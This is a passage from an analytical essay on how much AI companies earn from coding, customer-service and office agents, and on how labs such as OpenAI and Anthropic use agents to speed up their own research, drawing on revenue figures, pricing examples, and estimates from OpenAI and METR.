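The last column shows what Cursor would have supplied if it had spent all its revenue on Claude. It could have spent more, since 鲍 reports that serving customers persistently cost Cursor more than they paid (a negative gross margin). But it would have had to spend about six times its revenue to supply 40% of Anthropic's in early 2025. The claim doesn't fit 2024 either. Anthropic's revenue that year was $386 million, and 40% of that is $154 million, while Cursor's run rate was only $65 million in November.

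The employee may have meant only revenue from the API that Anthropic sells directly. Subscriptions brought in 17% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and cloud marketplaces 47%, which leaves about 36% for direct API sales. At the end of the year, those sales were running at around $2.9 billion annualised. If Cursor bought $1.2 billion of Claude through the direct API, it would have supplied 41% of that revenue. This reading makes the employee's number possible, although it fits late 2025 better than the early days the employee was describing.

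Cursor more plausibly accounted for about a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue than for half of it, with Copilot and smaller tools adding to that. Cursor's share has probably fallen since. At $4 billion a year, its entire revenue would be less than a tenth of what Anthropic earned from metered use outside Claude Code in the third quarter of 2026. The middle estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue assumed that a quarter of this metered use was coding. If so, most of that coding would have to come from Copilot, other tools and companies' own systems.

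### Competing with a supplier

Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately told Cursor executives that the tool was more of a research project than a major product, according to 鲍. Claude Code became Cursor's strongest competitor within months, and OpenAI's Codex also came to compete with Cursor.

A reseller that competes with its own supplier is in a weak position. Suppose the tokens for a job cost the reseller $8 at API prices, while the supplier spends $3 to produce them. The supplier can sell the finished job for $6 and keep $3, but a reseller that matches that price loses $2. The supplier, here the laboratory, could therefore use its lower costs to push down the reseller's prices. FutureSearch's breakdown raised the opposite worry, that resellers would push down what a laboratory could charge for agents. Cursor had reason to fear for its supply as well as its margins,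 because Anthropic had cut off access for Windsurf, another coding start-up, during talks over Windsurf's sale.

Cursor's revenue rose at least fivefold between April and the end of 2025, a period that includes most of Claude Code's first year. Many developers announced on social media that they were leaving Cursor for Claude Code, but such posts are weak evidence. Claude Code evidently took a large part of the market's growth without reducing Cursor's revenue.

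GitHub sells its rivals' agents along with its own. Copilot subscribers can run Claude Code and Codex inside Copilot. This makes coding revenue even harder to trace, because a payment for Copilot may end up as revenue for Claude Code.

### Cheaper models and models of their own

On 5 January 2026 Truell called an urgent all-staff meeting and said that Cursor had to build its own models. The company was already selling about $1 billion of AI coding a year and losing money on it. It built its Composer family of coding models on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so Cursor pays for the machines but doesn't pay a supplier for each token.

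Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, the May version of its in-house model. One of its engineers told Bao's (鲍) source that developers liked Composer because it was fast and cheap when AI bills were straining budgets. TMTPost (钛媒体) credits Cursor's in-house models with the recovery in its gross margin.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report that names Cursor's maker, Airbnb and DoorDash among American companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, the report calls the trend a security risk and recommends keeping such models out of federal contract work. Cursor counts about 60% of the Fortune 500 among its customers, and some of those firms sell to the government, so it could lose business under such a rule.

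Cursor (2026) presented its acquisition by SpaceX as a way to get enough computing power for stronger models that cost less to run, and pointed to Grok 4.6 as an early result. Musk said that recent versions of Grok improved markedly after training on large amounts of Cursor's data, which may help to explain why SpaceX paid 15 to 22 times Cursor's annual revenue.

GitHub is also trying to lower the cost of each task. According to Cross, the strongest setting of its new agent, Copilot Fusion, scored within two points of Claude Code on a coding index in GitHub's own tests, at about half the average API cost.

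This makes API revenue a worse measure of demand for AI coding. When Cursor moves a task from Claude to Composer, Anthropic loses the sale and the developer notices little difference. In the example of the $1 repair, the industry's combined revenue would fall by Anthropic's 75 cents, even though the developer paid the same amount for the same repair.

### What developers are paying for

Cursor now advertises completed work, inviting developers on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, to hand off tasks. In September it introduced a feature for whole projects, such as moving a program to a new system or building a complete app. A coordinating agent can keep track of such a project for months and delegate work to thousands of other agents, according to Lindh's *Introducing Projects*.

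Copilot's bills are better evidence than advertising of what people buy. Completions don't use credits, so extra charges are for chat and agents. A Pro+ customer who pays $150 to $250 on top of the $39 subscription spends about 80 to 87% of the total on this usage beyond the allowance, so for these customers, at least, the editor is now a small part of the purchase.

Credits pay for tokens, so the customer owes the same amount whether the agent fixes the fault or fails. The demonstration on Cursor's home page sorts tasks into those in progress and those ready for review, so a person still decides whether the work is good. A seller confident in its agents could charge only for changes the customer accepts and bear the cost of failures itself, but neither GitHub's credits nor Anthropic's token prices work that way.

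As with Claude Code, the amounts look more like spending on tools than on staff. Cursor's average of $225 to $333 a month is 2 to 3% of the $10,000 a month that FutureSearch used as the price of a software development agent. Even $600, the top of Chen's range for a team's monthly spending per developer, is only 6% of that price.

While Cursor's margins were negative, investors rather than developers paid for part of its spending on models. If Cursor was spending $1.5 billion a year on Claude at the end of 2025 against $1 billion of revenue, the $0.5 billion difference would have been about 6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Even this high guess at Cursor's losses is far too small to explain Anthropic's growth, though other start-ups may also have been spending investors' money on models.

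The discounts on Copilot's individual plans may be another subsidy, depending on what GitHub pays for its models. Businesses have lost their discounts, so their spending since September is a better guide to what the product is worth to them. The managers in Chen's account watch costs as closely as OpenAI's business customers do, so their spending is probably no longer mainly an experiment. Customers are much less committed to a particular seller than to having a coding tool. The developers who publicly cancelled Cursor kept paying for a coding agent but switched to Anthropic's.

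## Agents sold for work other than coding

Programmers usually review what Cursor or Claude Code produces before using it. FutureSearch's breakdown relied on agents that need much less supervision. Three of its five kinds of agent work outside software and research: assistants, customer service agents, and knowledge workers such as analysts. Companies now sell products for all three, but only customer service agents regularly finish the work without help from an employee.

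### Completing a job or assisting a worker

An agent completes a job if its result takes effect before any worker has checked it. It assists if a worker sets the task, checks the result and is responsible for it. The distinction doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes alone. An agent that spends an hour building a sales report from forty files is assisting if an analyst then corrects the report. An agent that takes two minutes to tell a caller whether a dental plan covers a crown completes the job, because the caller gets the answer before any worker checks it.

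According to 华尔街见闻, the S-1 instead sorts products into chatbots, copilots inside a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that accept a goal and work on it for a long time. These types differ in how long the software works alone, so a virtual collaborator could either complete jobs or assist with them.

| Product | Work | Completes or assists | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Customers' calls and messages | Completes | The customer deals only with the agent unless it passes the case on |
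| Fin | Customers' calls and messages | Completes most cases | Staff handle the rest through a help desk |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Customer service, sales, internal requests | Both | Some agents close cases alone, while others help employees |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Documents, email, meetings | Assists | An employee asks for each piece of work and uses it |
| Claude Cowork | Office tasks across files and applications | Mostly assists | It takes many steps alone, but the user approves the result |
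| ChatGPT Work and Dots | Office tasks and personal errands | Mostly assists | They act for one user, who sets the goal |

Sellers' descriptions don't reliably show whether a product augments workers or replaces them. The analyst Rebecca Wettemann told SiliconANGLE (2025) that customers find a message about augmenting workers "less scary" than one about replacing them, so a seller has reason to say "augment" in both cases.

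### The sellers of customer service agents

Sierra, which OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor founded with the former Google executive Clay Bavor, sells agents that answer calls and messages for large companies. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its run rate passed $400 million in October 2026 and that almost half of the 50 largest American companies are customers. Sacra puts the run rate at $26 million at the end of 2024, $130 million a year later and $200 million in May 2026, so it doubled in the five months to October. Sierra has hundreds of customers, so the average one pays more than $400,000 a year.

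Fin, formerly called Intercom, has a similar run rate but very different customers. Acquiry reports more than $400 million from over 30,000 companies, or about $13,000 each. The company says its agent resolves 76% of support queries without a person (Quartz, 2026). But much of the $400 million probably comes from software for human support staff. The company still sells a help desk, and Sacra's *Decagon vs Sierra* puts its 2024 revenue at $343 million. The same comparison estimates that Decagon, a smaller rival, had a run rate of $35 million in November 2025.

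The largest figure comes from Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep track of customers. Salesforce (2026) reported a run rate above $1.5 billion for its Agentforce agents at the end of July, more than 240% higher than a year before. That is about 3% of the company's annualised revenue. In the same quarter, Salesforce began to include Slackbot, an assistant for employees, and Headless 360, another of its AI products, so the figure isn't a clean measure of revenue from agents that complete jobs.

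July's figure for Agentforce revenue may be the last, because Salesforce left Agentforce out of its next quarterly results and put its AI revenue in a $3.7 billion segment with data and platform products (Jadeja, 2026, *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders*). Salesforce also completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin that quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*), so Fin's revenue will be harder to follow too.

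Salesforce still publishes a count of "agentic work units". Customers used 3.2 billion of them in the quarter to July and 7.2 billion in the next quarter. Dividing one-fourth of the July run rate by 3.2 billion gives about 12 cents per unit. Nobody sells a resolved complaint for that price, so most units must be much smaller pieces of work. Salesforce counts updating a record as one unit, the same as resolving a case. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people's work the agents do.

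### Charging by case, by seat and by token

Sierra charges for outcomes. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) gives as examples a resolved problem, a paid insurance claim, an originated loan and a subscriber who decides to stay. If the agent fails, the customer owes nothing for that attempt. Sierra bears the cost of failures, so it needs an agent that usually succeeds. Its revenue rises with the amount of work that employees no longer do, which makes revenue per case the closest thing in any of these accounts to a measure of replaced labour. The measure is imperfect because some callers would have given up before reaching a person, and because Sierra and its customer have to agree on what "resolved" means when a caller hangs up.

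Charging by seat gives the seller the opposite incentive. Suppose a support centre with 1,000 staff pays $100 a month per seat for the software in which they record cases. If an agent takes over the work of 300 people, the software company loses $30,000 a month. At $1.50 per resolved case, it would need to resolve 20,000 cases a month to make that up, or 67 for each person replaced. A busy employee handles that many in a few days, so a seller with a reliable agent should want to stop charging by seat. Stanciuc reports that Zendesk, an established maker of support software, is also moving towards charging by outcome.

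A customer who pays by the token pays the same whether the agent replaces an employee or helps one. Agentforce's pricing falls somewhere between these methods. Salesforce sells part of it through prepaid Flex Credits that customers use up and refill, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q2 FY 2027*, and part through premium licences for employees.

If agents were replacing many of its customers' staff, Salesforce should be losing seats. In the August earnings call transcribed in The Motley Fool's *Salesforce (CRM) Q2 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Marc Benioff said that seats for sales, service and Slack had all grown over the year. This is decent evidence against large cuts so far, though multi-year contracts would delay the effect, and Salesforce could be gaining seats from new customers while existing ones cut theirs. Salesforce sells agents for sales work,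 but it employs 15,000 account executives itself and plans to hire 1,200 more.

### What a resolved case costs

Sacra's *Sierra vs Decagon* estimates that Sierra charges about $1.50 per resolution, while Sacra's *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel* gives a range of $0.99 to $1.50. Bordeaux's *Sierra* (2026) puts the average cost of an inbound call handled by a person at $10 to $20, including wages, overhead and the cost of replacing staff who leave.

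Suppose a company receives 1,000 calls, pays $15 for each one that a person handles, and has an agent that resolves 70% of them alone. That rate is between those of Salesforce's own help agent, which resolves 64% of its cases alone, and Fin's agent, which resolves 76%.

| | People handle every call | Agent resolves 700 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls handled by people, at $15 | $15,000 | $4,500 |
| Calls resolved by the agent, at $1.50 | $0 | $1,050 |
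| Total | $15,000 | $5,550 |

The company's costs fall by 63%. Most of its remaining spending goes to people, so raising the resolution rate would save much more than lowering the price per resolution. If the agent were free, total costs would fall only to $4,500, but if it resolved 90% of calls at $1.50 each, they would fall to $2,850.

The example overstates the saving a little, because the calls the agent passes on are likely to be difficult and take longer. If those 300 calls cost $20 each, the total is $7,050 and the saving is 53%. To save on wages, the company also has to cut staff or hire fewer people than it would have. Bordeaux puts labour at 60 to 80% of a contact centre's costs. Other costs, such as rent, don't fall as soon as the agent starts.

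The $15 may be too high as well. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and handles 40 calls a day for 230 days, each call costs about $6.50. At $15 per call, the same employee would handle only 17 calls a day. The agent's price is 10% of the human cost at $15 per call and 23% at $6.50, so in both cases the seller collects a small part of what the labour cost.

This converts to a price per worker replaced, which can be compared with the monthly prices in FutureSearch's breakdown. Someone who handles 17 calls a day handles about 4,000 a year, for which Sierra would charge $6,000, or $500 a month. For 40 calls a day, it would charge $1,150 a month. FutureSearch used $2,000 a month for a low-end agent. The heaviest users of Claude Code on Enterprise plans spend up to about $1,500 a month on an agent that helps them do their jobs. So an agent that replaces a worker can bring in less money than one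 that helps a worker, if the replaced worker was paid little and several companies offer the same service.

If Sierra earned its whole $400 million at $1.50 per case, its agents would resolve about 267 million cases a year. That is the work of 29,000 people at the faster pace or 67,000 at the slower one, compared with the more than 17 million customer service representatives Bordeaux counts worldwide. Sierra probably resolves fewer cases than that, because it presumably charges much more for a loan than for a question about opening hours.

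Individual contracts can still be large. The insurer Guardian is giving Sierra's agents about a million calls a year on dental benefits, along with payments and claim checks, according to Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*. At the estimated price of $1.50 per resolved call, a million resolved calls would bring Sierra $1.5 million. The US Army expects up to 55 million Agentforce conversations a month. At $1.50 each, 55 million a month would cost about $1 billion a year, two-thirds of Agentforce's run rate in July, so the Army is very likely paying far less than Sierra's price.

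### Office work

Microsoft's Copilot has more than 30 million paid seats, according to Jadeja, which probably makes it the most widely bought AI product for office work. If the average price after discounts is between $10 and $30 a month, Copilot brings in between $3.6 billion and $10.8 billion a year, several times as much as Agentforce. Aschenbrenner had this sort of business in mind with the $100 office add-on, but Copilot has a lower price and about a quarter as many buyers. Microsoft sells a seat for each employee, so it would lose revenue if those employees left.

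Claude Cowork can do more of a task alone. It reads files, operates applications and carries out a series of steps. Anthropic launched it in January 2026 as "Claude Code for the rest of your work", at first only for Max subscribers, and added it to the $20 Pro plan four days later, according to Willison (2026), *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*. Cowork mostly assists users, because they "keep the final say", according to the summary of *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, Anthropic's September announcement that it was merging the two.

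People use Cowork most often for administration. Anthropic classified 1.2 million anonymised sessions from May, and 33.4% concerned business processes, such as compiling scattered documents into one report, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Decoder gives smaller shares for software development (8.7%), research (6.4%), data analysis (5.8%) and sales operations (4%). Developers use Cowork too, but Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* describes their use as communication around their programming. Most of this work is closer to the chores that people in any job would like to delegate than to the analyst's or consultant's job that FutureSearch had in mind for knowledge workers.

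Anthropic states in its S-1, as Rijo quotes it, that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Cowork was nine months old when Anthropic filed. Nine months after its own research preview, Claude Code's run rate was approaching or just past $1 billion. Anthropic's comparison covers adoption, not revenue, so it doesn't establish that Cowork now earns at least as much.

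That doesn't follow, because adoption counts users or organisations, and Cowork came free with plans that many of them already had. A Pro subscriber who starts using it still pays $20. On an Enterprise plan, Cowork adds to the token bill, but users without Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month on chat and Cowork together in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue was also almost 13 times as high in the quarter it released Cowork as in the quarter it released Claude Code, so a smaller proportion of its customers could produce a faster start. Even $1 billion would be only about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

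The adoption figure is better evidence about demand. Office workers tried an agent at least as quickly as programmers had, and their spending on tokens could rise if they use it more heavily. VentureBeat reports that Jensen, an Anthropic executive, predicted Claude would do for knowledge work in 2026 what it had done for developers in 2025. Measured by spending per user, that hadn't happened by September. The agent's merger with chat will make such a change harder to detect, because a single conversation can now turn from a question into a long task.

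### Personal tasks

OpenAI reports no separate revenue for its consumer agents, which come with ChatGPT subscriptions. The Dots that run personal errands also do office work. Wheatley reports that a new plugin connects them to Salesforce's customer records, so a person could use the same agent to prepare for a sales meeting and book a holiday.

Demand for agents that run personal errands seems modest so far. Personal assistance made up 3.8% of Cowork sessions, which is the best evidence available, although Cowork is designed for offices. There is also a limit on what people will pay for these agents. An agent that books a dentist's appointment saves its user ten minutes of unpaid time and replaces no worker, except perhaps for the few people who employ an assistant, so there is usually no wage to compare with its price. This part of FutureSearch's forecast depended on many people paying $200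 a month, but the average ChatGPT subscriber pays about $17.

### Why coding came first

A coding agent can run a program's tests, see which ones fail and try again before anyone looks at its work. The S-1 lists testing and debugging among the things Claude Code does. AI developers can also use such tests to grade very large numbers of practice tasks during training. Office work seldom has comparable tests. For example, no program can check whether a slide deck will persuade the board.

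Customer service complicates this explanation. If countable results were all that mattered, it should have led, because Sierra can count successes well enough to charge for them, while GitHub and Anthropic charge for tokens whether or not the code works. The difference may be how soon the agent gets feedback. A failed test appears within seconds, so a coding agent can correct its mistake, but a support agent that has misread a refund policy may get no signal until the customer calls back, and perhaps not even then.

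Developers also took up the new tools early. Software development made up more than a third of Claude's use worldwide in September 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. By contrast, Benioff told investors in August that most of the customers he meets had not started their "AI transformations", and that some had only a failed experiment. But Benioff sells such transformations, so he would be inclined to think this, and Cowork's fast start suggests that office workers are not especially slow to adopt AI tools. Early adoption explains why coding revenue arrived first, but not why people who already use Claude at work spend so much less if they don't have Claude Code.

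Programming also has the advantage that its material is already digital. A program is text in files, and an agent can operate most of a programmer's tools by typing commands. In customer service, Sacra estimates that about 80% of interactions in the United States still take place by phone, and Sierra sends its own engineers to connect each agent to a customer's billing and record systems. This work is slow and expensive, which is consistent with the late growth of these companies. The same explanation fits office work less well, since spreadsheets and email are digital too. The obstacle in office work may be that information is scattered across many systems with different permissions, which would explain why so much of Cowork's use consists of gathering it.

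Finally, programmers can undo mistakes. They keep every earlier version of a program and can let an agent work on a separate copy. Anthropic had to build some of this protection for Cowork. It runs Cowork in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files, Fortune (2026) reports. A payment to the wrong person is harder to reverse. Yet Sierra's agents already take card payments, so companies will accept some irreversible actions if they can set limits on them. Code that has gone live can also do permanent damage. Being able to undo mistakes probably makes people more willing to let an agent work unattended, but the evidence that it matters is weaker than the evidence for testing or early adoption.

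Coding's lead in revenue is also larger than its lead in the amount of work done. Programmers are expensive, and a coding agent can use many tokens on one task, so a seller can charge a lot and still look cheap next to a programmer's pay. A resolved phone call replaces perhaps $15 of somebody's time. Even if agents were equally good at both jobs, an hour of replaced programming would bring in more than an hour of replaced phone work.

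### The size of this revenue beside coding's

Adding up the named sellers' revenue gives a rough size for the business of agents that complete customer service cases. The low figure for Agentforce is the run rate of just over $500 million that CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* reports for autumn 2025, before Salesforce widened the definition. The high figure assumes growth continued after July at the pace of the preceding three quarters. Fin's low figure is a guess at the agent's share of the total. Decagon's high figure assumes it has grown as fast as Sierra.

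| Annualised revenue | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | $0.5B | $2.2B |
| Sierra | $0.4B | $0.4B |
| Fin | $0.1B | $0.4B |
| Decagon | $0.04B | $0.13B |
| Total | $1.0B | $3.1B |

If coding makes up 28 to 59% of Anthropic's sales, its coding revenue in the third quarter comes to an annual rate of $19 billion to $40 billion. The named sellers therefore earn between 3% and 16% of what Anthropic alone earns from coding. Including OpenAI's coding revenue would lower that percentage, while including agents that companies build for themselves, such as a retailer's own service bot, would raise it.

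Including the office assistant Copilot raises the total considerably, to between $4.6 billion and $13.9 billion, or 12 to 73% of Anthropic's coding revenue. Cowork, ChatGPT Work and Dots would add to this, but neither company reports how much. Anthropic's revenue from everything except coding is about $38 billion a year in the middle estimate, but that includes ordinary chat and every other use of the API, so it is only a very loose upper limit on what its other agents earn.

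The coding figure also includes some office work. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which Digital Today summarises, 51% of sessions were for writing and modifying code and 10% were for documents and presentations. Claude Code earns about $16 billion a year in the middle estimate. If a tenth of that came from documents and presentations, it would be $1.6 billion, about as much as Agentforce's whole run rate in July. The actual amount is probably smaller, since a slide deck likely needs fewer tokens than a large program, but Claude Code may well be one of the higher-earning agents for office work.

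## AI research automation inside the laboratories

Anthropic earns money when an engineer at a bank uses Claude Code, but it earns nothing and pays for the computers when one of its own researchers uses the tool to set up a training experiment. Short-timeline scenarios depend on this internal use, which appears in a company's accounts only as a research cost.

Using chips for research can reduce revenue. A company that moves a tenth of its chips from customers to research has fewer tokens to sell that month, although its next model may arrive sooner. Slow sales growth could therefore mean that customers have lost interest, or that the company is using more of its computing power for research.

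### How the scenario divides computing power

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shifts its computing power heavily towards research. Dean measures the total in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip widely used in 2024, and divides it among six uses. One is generating synthetic data, material that models produce to train other models.

| Share of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
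|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The customers' share of chips falls by more than half between 2026 and late 2027, but the total grows so fast that the number serving customers still rises from 1.1 million to about 2 million. Over the same period, the number used for research experiments rises from 240,000 to more than 5 million.

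Running the AI researchers never takes more than 6% of the laboratory's computing power. Dean reasons that running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments. A laboratory could thus automate most of its research while using only a small part of its computing power to run the AI researchers.

Dean's revenue forecast also implies that each chip serving customers earns about twice as much in 2027 as in 2026. Revenue of $45 billion on 1.1 million chips in 2026 is about $40,000 per chip, and $140 billion on an average of 1.8 million chips in 2027 is about $78,000. The number of these chips grows by only about 60%, so the company can triple its sales only if customers pay far more for what each chip produces, as they would for the expensive agents in FutureSearch's breakdown.

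Dean calls this division a best guess, and its starting point is open to doubt. In Dean's figures for 2024, training runs use ten times as much computing as experiments. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites the research group's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to research and experiments, not final training runs. The two sources may classify computing differently, since a trial run could count as either training or an experiment. But if Epoch AI is right, laboratories already used a lot of computing for experiments before agents could help with them, so heavy use of computing for experiments is poor evidence of automation.

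### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published two reports on how its research staff use agents. The first, *Research acceleration*, came out in September 2026. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

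In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished without any human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

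By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures do not isolate the change in capability. The success rate could rise because researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them hopeless tasks, or fall because researchers come to trust agents and assign harder ones.

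Results also varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Even agents that succeeded at most such tasks wouldn't be automated researchers, because people choose the tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced in the September data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

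OpenAI also measured its agents' running time. Before June, the total across the research organisation was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This total includes time spent on failed approaches, such as an agent running all night without success, so it doesn't mean the agents were equivalent to three extra researchers per person. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had many more chips by then.

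Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The evidence is anecdotal, but researchers have little reason to skip this help unless they have found better help elsewhere.

OpenAI concluded in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

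### What $2,400 a day is worth

In mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at API prices. By October, the median had risen to $2,400, and the 90th percentile had risen from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fits a trend consistent with these figures.

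A researcher who uses $2,400 worth of AI a day would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days. A hypothetical staff of 1,000 would use $0.6 billion worth, or 1.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion.

This calculation applies the median user's usage to everyone, so it understates the heaviest users. If the top 100 people each use at least $23,000 a day, they account for at least $575 million a year. The next 400 use at least $2,400 each, which adds $240 million. The total is more than $0.8 billion before counting the other half of the staff, but that is still only about 2% of revenue.

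The median researcher's agent use comes to $600,000 a year, or $50,000 a month. That is two and a half times the $20,000 a month that FutureSearch used as the price of a research agent, and more than 30 times what the heaviest users of Claude Code on Anthropic's Enterprise plans spend. Agents are therefore being used on the scale that the forecast expected customers to buy, but inside a laboratory that charges nobody for it.

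List prices are a poor measure of what this use is worth, though. OpenAI pays only what the tokens cost to produce. If that were 40% of the list price, tokens listed at $0.6 billion would cost it $240 million. When chips are scarce, the true cost is higher, because every token a researcher uses is one that OpenAI can't sell. Even then, the list price is the right figure only if a customer would have paid it in full.

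The dollar figure can also rise without any more research getting done. OpenAI says the increase may partly reflect a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. Researchers don't pay the bill, so they have less reason to avoid waste than OpenAI's business customers, who now compare costs with results. The trend also can't continue for long. If use doubled every month for another six months, $0.8 billion a year would become $52 billion, which is more than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on all its computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

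A survey in the November report measures the value of coding agents more directly. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, the second answer means that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but researchers compete for computing power and would be unlikely to offer almost a third of it for a minor convenience.

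### How sales and research support each other

Customers help pay for the computers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power. In Dean's forecast for 2026, revenue of $45 billion covers the full $40 billion cost of computing. But OpenAI's $50 billion commitment is about three times its 2025 computing budget and exceeds its annualised revenue for the third quarter, so investors have to supply part of the money.

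AI companies also use the products they sell in their own research. Codex, for example, is a coding agent for OpenAI's customers and a research tool for its staff. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, compares its use inside and outside the company. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for work there, while outside organisations are moving the same way more slowly and unevenly. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. OpenAI staff and paid contractors conducted the study, but it relies on usage logs, which are harder to bias than survey answers.

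A laboratory can start automating research with the products it sells, without first developing a separate research agent. Every improvement that helps a customer's programmers also helps the laboratory's own, and customers pay for part of the development.

Even large revenue from research agents sold to outsiders would be hard to see, because a university group or a smaller AI developer that uses Codex to run training experiments would appear in OpenAI's figures as an ordinary business customer. The published figures therefore don't show whether FutureSearch's fifth kind of agent, the R&D researcher, has found a market. They do show that neither company presents such an agent as a separate line of business.

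Customers and researchers still compete for the same chips, and a laboratory may be able to reassign them quickly. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, Astra's share of the chips used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell sharply, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers rarely leave spare capacity idle. It doesn't prove that a company could reassign chips that serve customers as easily, because these chips stayed within research.

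### Anthropic's estimate and METR's investigation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may overrate Claude's contribution. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. The trend could still overstate how quickly Claude's contribution grew, because a task counts as led by Claude only once that contribution is large enough. Many similar tasks could pass this threshold within a few months even if Claude's contribution to each grew gradually.

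The 26% is also easy to mistake for a measure of speed. Suppose that Claude's share of the work took no time at all and that people did the rest exactly as before. The pace of research would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

A larger speed-up would require Claude to help with the other 74%, or to do useful work that nobody would otherwise have time for, and it probably does some of both.

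Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of a researcher's job, so this result matters more than the amount of code Claude writes. But the test covered only difficult points, so it provides little evidence about routine choices.

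In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was then beginning an investigation inside the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was not paid but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

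METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

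*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is the better guide. For each estimate, the table attributes 80% of the increase in speed to AI, following METR.

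| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier rate | Pace due to AI |
|---|---|---|
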